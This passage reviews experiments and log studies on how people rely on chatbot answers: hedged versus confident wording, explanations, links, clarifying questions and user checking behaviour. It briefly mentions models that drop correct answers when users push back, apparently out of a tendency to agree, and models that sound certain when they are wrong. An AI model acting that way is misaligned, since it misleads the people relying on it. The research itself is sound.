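In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models gave by default. They generally overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. They were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. Participants who thought they knew a subject well did no better. With GPT-3.5, their expected calibration error was 0.29, the same as for everyone else.

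The choice of questions may have exaggerated both gaps. Participants couldn't know that the researchers had included so many questions on which the model was unsure. Someone used to a chatbot being right 80% of the time could reasonably have expected the same here, and would have looked overconfident. Choosing questions across a wide range of model confidence probably also raised the model's AUC, because answers at 0.3 and 0.9 are easier to rank than answers all near 0.9. If the researchers applied their AUC formula as printed, with no credit for ties, it would also have lowered the scores of readers who often gave the same round number. These objections apply less to their second experiment, which mainly compares different wordings of answers to the same questions.

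In that experiment, 179 other participants read explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, in three lengths. The researchers rotated these nine styles so that each question appeared about equally often in each, which made the wording unrelated to whether an answer was right. For all three models, participants gave the lowest estimates to answers with "I am not sure", higher estimates to those with "I am somewhat sure", and the highest to those with "I am sure".

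Some of this effect may come from the reasons that followed the hedge. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity as what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. But when the researchers told it to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Readers could have lowered their estimates because of this argument rather than the words "I am not completely sure". The shortest style avoids this problem because it gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

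Participants' confidence in the answers also rose with length, from the style without reasons (median 9 words) to short explanations (24 to 34, depending on the model) to long ones (64 to 115). But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest style. In the researchers' statistical test, these results were about four times as probable if length had no effect on this ability as if it had one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants processed the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy.

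### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. They used two thresholds to divide the model's confidence into low, medium and high, and kept only the ratings in which the wording suited the level. For low-confidence answers, for example, they kept only the ratings from people who had read "I am not sure". In the remaining ratings, the readers' calibration error was much closer to the model's, and their AUC was higher than with the default explanations for all three models.

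This is good evidence that readers can use wording that carries information, but it comes from a simulation, and nobody in the experiment used a system with reliable hedges. Participants saw "I am sure" about as often on weak answers as on strong ones, so they had little reason to trust the phrase. People who used a system with reliable hedges for some time might learn to rely on them more, and the benefit could then be larger than the simulation suggests. The researchers also optimised the two thresholds on their data, although they report that the exact values made little difference.

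Better estimates didn't lead to better decisions. Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also had to choose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. Their accuracy didn't improve when the researchers selected the cases with matched wording. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they had little knowledge to help them find a better one. In everyday use, a hedge can help such readers if it prompts them to check the answer elsewhere.

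### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw a fictional search engine's answers, which they could check against other sources. The researchers had adapted these answers from ones Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

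One group saw the answers without hedges. In another, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The remaining group worked without the system. These are the researchers' estimates for each group:

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
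|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the system's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Intention to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people less confident in the system's answers and less likely to agree with them. They also made people more accurate, though no more accurate than the group without AI. The impersonal hedges mostly had effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. The two groups with hedges differed significantly from each other only in their intention to use the system, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

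Participants who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 71% of the hedged answers and 85% of the unhedged ones. Among those who saw first-person hedges, the figures were 73% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. "I'm not sure" may have made people more cautious about the whole system, including its unhedged answers, while "It's not clear" may have mainly affected the answers that contained it. This would fit the first-person group's lower intention to use the system.

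Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 said it could not answer that particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Three thought its programmers had set a threshold below which it would add a warning. A few suspected motives unrelated to the answer, such as avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. The pronoun affected these explanations. In the first-person group, 21% blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed the evidence or the difficulty of the question.

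None of these explanations was correct, because the researchers had added the hedges at random. Participants had inferred that the system was unsure from phrases that carried no information about its confidence. The hedges also affected how often participants checked the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

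Random hedges can't tell anyone which answers are wrong. They probably raised accuracy here because half of the system's answers were wrong, which made extra caution worthwhile. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the system was right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong. If a share e of the system's answers were wrong and people reacted in the same way, the hedge would change their accuracy by

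8.4e − 3.0(1 − e) percentage points.

This is a gain of 2.7 points when half the answers are wrong, but a loss of 1.9 points when only one in ten is. Such a hedge would help only if more than about 26% of answers were wrong. For the impersonal hedges, which made people reject more right answers, the threshold would be about 43%. These figures are rough and come from a small set of questions, but they suggest that adding hedges at random to a mostly accurate system would do more harm than good.

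### Reliance on plain statements

Zhou and colleagues, who traced the reluctance to hedge to preference training in *Relying on the Unreliable*, also measured how often people rely on different phrases. They collected the phrases that nine models from 2023 or earlier used most often when asked to express their certainty. Participants then saw difficult questions about capital cities, each with a reply from an AI named Marvin that broke off before the answer, such as "I'm certain it's". They decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up themselves later.

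The 25 participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after either a firm opening or a plain one such as "The answer is", but only about 10% of the time after a hedged one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people interpret an answer without a marker as certain. This matters because the models they tested rarely used markers unless a prompt encouraged them to.

The participants' inference was reasonable in this experiment because Marvin hedged some answers, so an unhedged answer could well be one that Marvin was sure of. The same inference fails for a chatbot that never hedges. The experiment doesn't show whether people would notice this after using such a chatbot for a while, or keep making the inference they learned from human speakers.

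A reliance rate of 90% also doesn't mean that readers thought the answers were 90% likely to be right. In later versions of the game, players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. To score well, they should rely on any answer they think is more likely right than wrong, whether they give it a 55% chance or a 95% chance. Their choice therefore shows only whether they put the chance above or below 50%. Outside the game, looking something up takes time, so people may well rely on answers they think are probably wrong.

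The phrases in this experiment came from older models, as did the answers that Kim and colleagues used. Their age matters less for how people react to "I'm not sure" than for how often a chatbot would write it today. But people have used chatbots more since then, which could have changed what they expect from a plain answer.

### The same hedge in another language

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied models and readers outside English. They gave GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included examples that encouraged the models to add a phrase expressing certainty or doubt to each answer. Crowdworkers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and the researchers trained classifiers on those ratings to label the Llama models'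 phrases.

On average, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For the Llama models the figures were 39% and 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but for the Llama models it made no significant difference. GPT-4o included the marker in only 29% of its English answers and 23% of its Mandarin answers, so these figures may not be typical of all its answers.

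The models' markers broadly followed the habits of each language. Hedges made up 59% of the markers GPT-4o used in Japanese. Emphatic markers made up 80% in Mandarin and 42% in English. A Japanese reader would therefore see many more hedges than a Mandarin reader who asked the same model the same questions.

Rathi and colleagues tested how readers respond by recruiting 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced so few hedges in it. Each participant saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, and for each one decided whether to rely on a reply that broke off before the answer, as in Zhou's experiment. Because the same people took part in both languages, differences in how trusting they were can't explain the results.

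Participants relied on replies more often in Japanese than in English, whether the replies were hedged, moderate or emphatic. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones. The researchers had expected that hedges might have less effect in Japanese, where speakers routinely use phrases meaning "I think" or "maybe". Even so, raters had classified Japanese sentences ending in "I think" as expressing weak certainty. How much people rely on a system therefore doesn't depend only on how sure it sounds, and a developer can't predict reliance on Japanese hedges from tests in English.

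Rathi and colleagues also report that people relied on plain statements more than on emphatic ones, whereas in Zhou's earlier experiment they relied on both about equally. Emphasis may have reduced reliance because "I'm absolutely certain" raises the possibility of doubt. Participants in Rathi's experiment relied on emphatic English replies only 66% of the time, compared with nearly 90% in Zhou's. The difference might come from the choice of phrases or from Rathi's participants being bilingual, but it shows that rates found in one experiment can't be assumed to hold in another.

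The researchers combined the results for models and readers into what they call overreliance risk. They multiplied the share of emphatic answers that were wrong by the rate at which people relied on emphatic replies:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's emphatic answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Reliance on emphatic replies | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
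| Overreliance risk | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

By this measure the risk is more than one and a half times as high in Japanese as in English. But the calculation applies only to emphatic answers, and doesn't take into account how often a model gives them. It also leaves out wrong answers in plain or hedged wording. The overall chance that a reader relies on a wrong answer would be

Σ (share of answers with a given wording × share of those that are wrong × reliance on that wording).

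Plain statements could make up most of this sum, since when nobody asks for markers, models mostly use plain statements, and people rely on them heavily. Even the full formula assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers with the same wording. That holds when the answer is hidden, but someone who can read a wrong answer may notice that it's implausible.

### Learning from a system's mistakes

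People who use a system repeatedly can learn how reliable its hedges are, as long as they find out when it was wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a longer game, in which participants played 50 rounds with Marvin, saw the complete answers, and received feedback after each decision. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. Each version of the game had 25 new participants. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% to exclude people who weren't trying, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

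In one version, Marvin used firm wording for every right answer and hedged every wrong one. Participants relied on 94% of the firm answers and 7% of the hedged ones in the early rounds, and on 99% and 1% after about 20 rounds. Hardly anyone could have known these capitals, so the participants must have been using the wording. This version is much easier than real use, because no chatbot's wording separates right answers from wrong ones so cleanly.

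In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers in firm wording during the first 20 rounds. Participants scored 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, when the wording was again perfectly reliable. When Marvin instead hedged five right answers, participants scored 66% at first but recovered to 98% in the later rounds.

Zhou and colleagues describe the participants who met confident errors as over-reliant, because they relied on 81% of the firm answers in the early rounds although only 66% were right. Under the game's scoring, however, a player who had only the wording to go by would have done best to rely on every firm answer, since each earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average. The lasting harm also seems to have been mainly that participants rejected good answers, rather than that they trusted too much. In the later rounds, every firm answer was right and every hedged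 one wrong, so participants could lose points only by rejecting a firm answer or relying on a hedged one. They relied on hedged answers about 9% of the time over the whole game, which is too little to account for most of the lost points.

Even so, 9% was higher than the 3% in the researchers' comparison group. Every hedged answer in this version was wrong, but some participants apparently stopped treating Marvin's hedges as warnings after seeing that its firm wording was unreliable. A model that misuses "I'm certain" may therefore also make its "I'm not sure" less effective.

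Dhuliawala and others found something similar with numerical confidence in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). As Zhou and colleagues summarise it, people who first encountered an overconfident system kept making poor decisions about when to rely on it, even after its confidence became accurate. Both findings resemble Tenney's result that witnesses lose more credibility after a confident error than after a hesitant one. However, the participants in all these studies learned about the errors. Someone who asks a chatbot for a stranger's birthday may never find out that the answer was wrong, and a confident error they don't discover won't lower their trust.

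### Moderate wording and a system's usual tone

Readers disagree most about wording between the extremes. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, some participants relied on phrases of moderate certainty and others didn't. Xu, Song and Lee studied different levels of uncertainty in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025) and, according to Rathi and colleagues, found that medium levels increased users' trust. If so, trust in a system doesn't simply fall as it hedges more. Users might take occasional doubt as a sign of honesty or care, but they could do so even if the hedges were random, as some of Kim's participants did when they credited the system with good reasons for its doubt.

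The Rel-A.I. experiments suggest that how people interpret a moderate phrase also depends on the other phrases the system uses. Zhou and colleagues had 50 people play with two systems that both used 20 moderate phrases, such as "I believe it's". One system also used 10 emphatic phrases, and the other used 10 weak hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases significantly less when they came from the system that also used emphatic ones, presumably because "I believe" sounded more doubtful alongside emphatic phrases than alongside weak hedges.

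This complicates the training methods that match each hedge to a fixed probability. If a developer trains a model to hedge more often, regular users may start to read its moderate phrases as more confident, even though each phrase still matches the same probability. A simulated reader that scores each answer without seeing the model's earlier ones would miss this change.

Readers' expectations about a subject also affect how much they rely on a system. In another of these experiments, people relied about 10% more on systems for questions involving calculation than for other questions, although the wording was equally confident. They were more willing to rely on a moderate phrase in mathematics than in law or philosophy, perhaps because they expect computers to be good at arithmetic. The meaning of Qwen3 32B's hedges also varied by subject, but it depended on how easy the questions were for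 the model, not on what readers expected.

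## Experiments on explanations, sources and tone

Most chatbot answers contain no hedge, but they usually come with other features, such as reasons, links, precise figures or a friendly question. Any of these could make an answer seem more certain. They could also help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. An experiment can test for both effects by comparing how readers respond when the system is right and when it is wrong.

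### The same answer with and without support

Kim, who led the experiment with hedged medical answers, studied other features of AI answers a year later with Vaughan and colleagues. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), they first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ultimately agreed with it in 9 of them. On a seven-point scale, they rated their confidence in these wrong answers at 6.15 on average, compared with 5.97 when they agreed with right ones. Participants said they had judged the answers by the explanations, the sources and any contradictions they noticed.

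The researchers then tested these features on 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one prepared reply from a fictional model called Theta. The replies varied in whether they were right, whether they included a one-paragraph explanation, and whether they included three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations. The researchers assigned these at random, so replies with an explanation or links were no more likely to be right than replies without them.

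| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when Theta was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

Confidence here means how sure participants were of their own final answer, which usually matched Theta's. When Theta gave only an answer, participants agreed with it more if it was wrong than if it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right.

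Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links on their own increased agreement with its right answers and reduced agreement with its wrong ones.

Which format is best depends on how often the system is right. If a is the share of its answers that are right, and readers react as they did in the experiment, their accuracy is

links only: 73.4a + 31.8(1 − a)

links and explanation: 79.9a + 23.1(1 − a)

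Links alone do slightly better at Theta's accuracy of 50%, but adding an explanation is better once the system is right more than about 57% of the time. For a system that is right 90% of the time, links alone give 69% and links with an explanation give 74%. The explanation helps here because readers accept more of what the system says, most of which is true, and not because they get better at finding errors.

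### Links that readers don't open

Participants opened at least one link in only 26% of the replies that contained links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Yet for right answers without an explanation, links raised average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50, although participants opened a link in only 28% of these replies. If those who opened one had started at the average and all ended at the maximum of 7, the overall average would have risen by only about 0.7, not 0.95. Some of the increase must therefore have come from people who only saw the links, unless those who opened them had started out much less confident than everyone else.

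Adding links to a wrong answer without an explanation raised participants' rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, even though the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and so would tend to contradict the answer. Across all wrong answers with links, participants who opened a link rated the justification at 4.08, compared with 4.87 for those who didn't and about 4.2 for wrong answers without links. Links therefore seem to have made wrong answers look better supported mainly to people who didn't open them, although the difference may partly be due to more sceptical participants being more likely to click.

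Opening a link was associated with better answers, but when Theta was wrong, most participants who opened one still answered incorrectly. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when participants had links but didn't open one and about 20% when there were no links.

Kim and colleagues suspect that broken or invented links could make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it, but they didn't test this. An experiment to measure the effect of weak citations directly would have to vary how well the linked pages support the claim while keeping the number and appearance of the links the same.

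### Why a contradiction tells a reader more than polish

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

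If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, however well they are written, and this includes separate replies to the same question. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, so a reader could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing anything about the model. If a question has only one right answer, a model can't be right more often than it gives its most common answer. If that answer makes up 40% of its replies, the model is right at most 40% of the time, even if every reply sounds certain.

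A fluent paragraph can be entirely false. Like the absence of a hedge, fluency helps readers judge accuracy only if it varies with accuracy, and a model may write equally well whether it is right or wrong.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of its 12 explanations for right answers did. Finding a contradiction would therefore have shown that the answer was wrong, but finding none would have raised the chance that it was right only from 50% to 57% (12 of 21). A contradiction is strong evidence of error, but its absence is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time without contradicting itself.

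The figures from 24 explanations can't be taken as general rates. The researchers produced the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. This may have led to more contradictions than ordinary errors would, although they found that the replies resembled those it gave to a plain question. A contradiction may also concern a side detail without affecting the main answer.

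Readers have to notice a contradiction before it can help them, which is easier in one paragraph than in a long report. One participant in the think-aloud study noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006, checked the details in three more exchanges, and reached the right answer. But models often change their answers when a user challenges them, which may reflect a tendency to agree with the user more than doubt about the facts. Asking the question again in a new conversation avoids that problem.

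### Explanations that readers can check

An explanation can help readers find errors if they can check its reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task. In the first, 27 master's students chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing an AI system's answer and again after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had affected another model's answer.

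| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then made them slightly more confident but no more accurate.

The second task used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty other students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them.

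| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the model's explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, though participants still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains the whole argument, so readers can check each step against the text. Someone reading an explanation about Brazil's population usually has no figures to check it against. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal logic better than visual patterns, but note that the tasks also differed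 in the models used and the quality of explanations. The paper reports the same test statistic for corrections and overall accuracy, so one is probably an error.

The probabilities helped little on the LSAT questions, where the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. On the visual puzzles, a different model spread its probabilities more widely. Students who saw these probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, while students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2%, though this difference could be due to chance.

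### Explaining the verdict or the uncertainty

A system could also explain why it is unsure. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, reproduces the experiment. Participants saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. They could open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

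One group read an explanation of the verdict. A second read about passages that raised or lowered the system's certainty, such as those where the documents conflicted with the claim or each other. A third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

The type of explanation made no difference to participants' confidence, which averaged 5.70 to 5.78 out of 7 in all three groups. Their confidence was slightly higher when the system's certainty was high (about 5.9) than when it was low (5.5 to 5.7, depending on the group). The system's certainty had a larger effect on whether participants used its verdicts. They used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

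Participants rated their confidence in their own decisions, so the ratings don't measure perceived confidence in the verdict. Someone who distrusted a verdict could be very sure that it needed more research. The explanations may therefore have changed what people thought of the verdicts without changing these ratings. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. One of these explanations, for the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as people spend building it, treated a phrase from the claim as supporting evidence, even though the document quoted the phrase to deny it.

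The percentages could mislead too. The researchers calculated certainty from how widely the model's probability was spread over the three possible verdicts. The system called the windmill claim false "with 31% certainty", which sounds as if the verdict was more likely wrong than right. But 31% can't have been the probability of the model's preferred verdict, because the most probable of three verdicts must have a probability of at least a third.

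In this experiment, high certainty was as common for wrong verdicts as for right ones, so it couldn't help readers find errors, though it could still affect them. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, probably because they read the documents. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, far more than opened links in Kim's experiment. Warren and colleagues think this was partly because the documents were on the same screen. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since 83% of the group without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups with them.

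The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess the documents' reliability from the format, the language and especially the use of statistics. Some found documents with figures more credible without knowing where the figures came from. A figure gives readers something specific to check, but a model can produce a precise false number as easily as a vague one.

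### Clarifying questions and a human-like manner

Ibrahim and colleagues list several features that could lead people to overestimate chatbots. Asking follow-up questions and expressing empathy can make a chatbot seem human, citations and assertive phrasing can make it seem expert, and agreeing with users can reinforce what they already believe. Their paper is a review that argues for better measurement, so it doesn't show how much each feature affects readers.

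In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of clarifying questions. They asked 180 people to evaluate an assistant's plans for three everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or arranging dinner for friends. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it replied. One of the three plans met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one.

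| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the plan unchanged (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered questions read less, felt more confident and accepted more plans of both kinds. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a questionnaire about trust alone would not have detected the change in behaviour.

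Some of this extra acceptance may have been reasonable, because the assistant used the answers to fit the plan to people's preferences, while the other group received randomly chosen options. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they reported the faults, so the overall comparison doesn't show that the questions made people worse at finding errors.

A comparison within that group gives better evidence of a problem. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install a smart lock personally, then offer a plan that respected the answer but had a two-week delivery time, although the user needed the lock installed within a week. When the fault concerned a subject the assistant had asked about, people accepted 60% of the plans and named the fault in 23% of cases, compared with 43% and 37% when the assistant hadn't asked about the subject. The question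 may have led people to think the assistant had dealt with everything on that subject. The plan also matched their stated preference on the subject, which could have increased acceptance by itself but doesn't easily explain why they named fewer faults.

This is some evidence that agreement with a user can hide an error, although the agreement concerned preferences, not the user's beliefs about facts. It doesn't show what a warm or flattering tone would do. The experiment with medical answers examined another human-like feature, first-person wording, by comparing first-person with impersonal hedges. The two differed significantly only in how willing people were to use the system again.

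None of these experiments varied fluency while keeping the content the same. Kim and colleagues suggest that the qualities that make explanations easy to follow may also lead people to rely on them too much. Steyvers similarly found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without improving their judgement. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would need to give people clumsy and polished versions of the same explanation.

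### The reader's own confidence

Two readers can respond differently to the same answer because one is surer of their own. Cohen and colleagues examined this in a post hoc analysis of the visual puzzles, using 206 cases in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. Students with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, while those with the highest confidence did so only 36% of the time. After adjusting for whether the student and the AI were right, each additional point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58. Over the four steps from lowest to highest, this is

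0.58⁴ ≈ 0.11

so the odds of switching were about nine times lower at the top of the scale than at the bottom. With only 27 students, these figures are rough.

Someone who keeps their own answer may therefore think the AI is fairly likely to be right, but less likely than they are. This is another reason reliance doesn't directly measure perceived confidence.

Whether a reader should resist the AI depends on how well founded their confidence is. Suppose the reader is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that only the reader is right is proportional to h(1 − a), and the chance that only the AI is right is proportional to a(1 − h), so the reader should keep their own answer only if h is greater than a. The researchers told students that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so the students should have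 kept only the answers they thought were more than 76% likely to be right. Working alone, they were right 37% of the time, though their average confidence was well above the middle of the scale.

AI systems can also affect people's confidence in their own answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed, even after the system was no longer present. In another study, people who solved LSAT-style problems with a language model scored about 3 points higher than a comparison baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. A third study found that people who overestimated their own competence relied too little on AI advice. A chatbot that sounds certain could lead readers to accept its errors and, if it also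 makes them surer of themselves, to reject good advice later.

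## Evidence from deployed systems

Records of chatbot conversations can show whether effects found in experiments with volunteers also appear in everyday use, where people choose their own questions and can stop reading whenever they like. Researchers running an experiment choose the questions, the wording and how often the system is wrong, but nobody controlled what else differed between the answers in these records.

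### Half a million answers and replies

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to let researchers collect, and the study used those up to July 2025.

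A language model sorted the replies by whether the user was checking, challenging or accepting the chatbot's answer. If a chatbot says that grant applications close on Friday, a user who asks "Are you sure?" is checking the answer, one who says the deadline is Monday is challenging it, and one who carries on without visible doubt is accepting it. Biswas and Lin excluded about a quarter of the answer-reply pairs, mostly because the answer made no checkable claim or the reply didn't engage with it. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 pairs. These figures are approximate, since a human coder who reviewed samples of the labels agreed with 89% of those for checking, 92% for challenging and 81% for accepting.

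The researchers searched each answer for phrases from a list of hedges, and counted it as uncertain if any appeared. By this measure, 62% of Grok's answers expressed uncertainty. Among ChatGPT answers in ShareChat that came from an identifiable model, the figure was 47% for reasoning models and 37% for others. These rates are higher than in the 2024 study, where five models never hedged unless told to, but those models were giving short answers to factual questions. A long answer about a holiday or a computer fault can easily contain a "may be" that has nothing to do with its main claim.

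### What a ratio of 1.10 amounts to

Biswas and Lin report their main results as relative risk ratios. For hedges and checking, the ratio is

RRR = [P(check) ÷ P(accept), with a hedge] ÷ [P(check) ÷ P(accept), without one]

A ratio of 1 means that users show the same balance of checking and accepting after hedged and unhedged answers. The researchers adjusted the ratios for topic, answer length, how far the conversation had gone and model.

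When an answer was worded uncertainly, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high as for unhedged answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. These are small differences. If users accepted 72% of unhedged answers, checked 12% and challenged 16%, they would accept 70.7% of hedged answers, check 13.0% and challenge 16.3%. Users would therefore check or challenge about one more answer in every 100 if the answers were hedged.

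Other features went with larger differences:

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Strong claims of certainty | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Suggestion to check the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Explicit link (less detailed adjustment) | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Users challenged responses that made strong claims of certainty slightly more often, the opposite of what the experiments would suggest. The difference in checking could be due to chance. But when Biswas and Lin analysed 11 versions of ChatGPT separately in WildChat, users checked and challenged such responses less in six versions and more in none. Even the direction of this relationship therefore depends on how one groups the data.

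Users' responses to hedges also varied by subject. In conversations about writing, users checked more (1.18) and challenged more (1.09) when responses contained hedges. In technical help, they checked slightly more (1.08) but challenged less (0.86). One possible explanation is that a user told that a fault "might" lie in the network settings has less to object to and more reason to ask a question.

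The wording of an answer is a poor predictor of what a user will do next. In one study, researchers using only features of the answer, including links and refusals, predicted the type of user reply with an average AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Using the subject, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation instead gave 0.59, and combining all these features gave 0.62.

Among conversations with at least five usable pairs, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Users who had just questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely than others to question the next. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers compared exchanges within the same conversation, so it mainly reflects differences between conversations, such as the user and the topic.

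### Why the laboratory effects look so much larger

In the game with the fictional AI Marvin, participants looked up about 10% of the answers that began plainly and 90% of those that began with a hedge. As a ratio of odds, which is comparable to a relative risk ratio when there are only two choices, this is

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 81

In Kim's experiment with medical answers, participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. The odds of a reported search were therefore about 1.7 times as high for hedged answers.

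Errors in detecting hedges probably explain only part of the gap. In a check of about 20 answers flagged as uncertain, 72% really were. If the other 28% drew the same replies as unhedged answers, the true ratio for checking would be about 1.14. Any hedges the phrase lists missed would also make the effect look smaller, but nobody counted them.

The difference in what readers saw probably matters more. Marvin's replies broke off before the answer, so participants had only the opening phrase to go by. Users of a real chatbot read the whole answer and often know something about the subject. The hedge might also concern a minor point, or be a phrase the chatbot uses so often that users no longer notice it.

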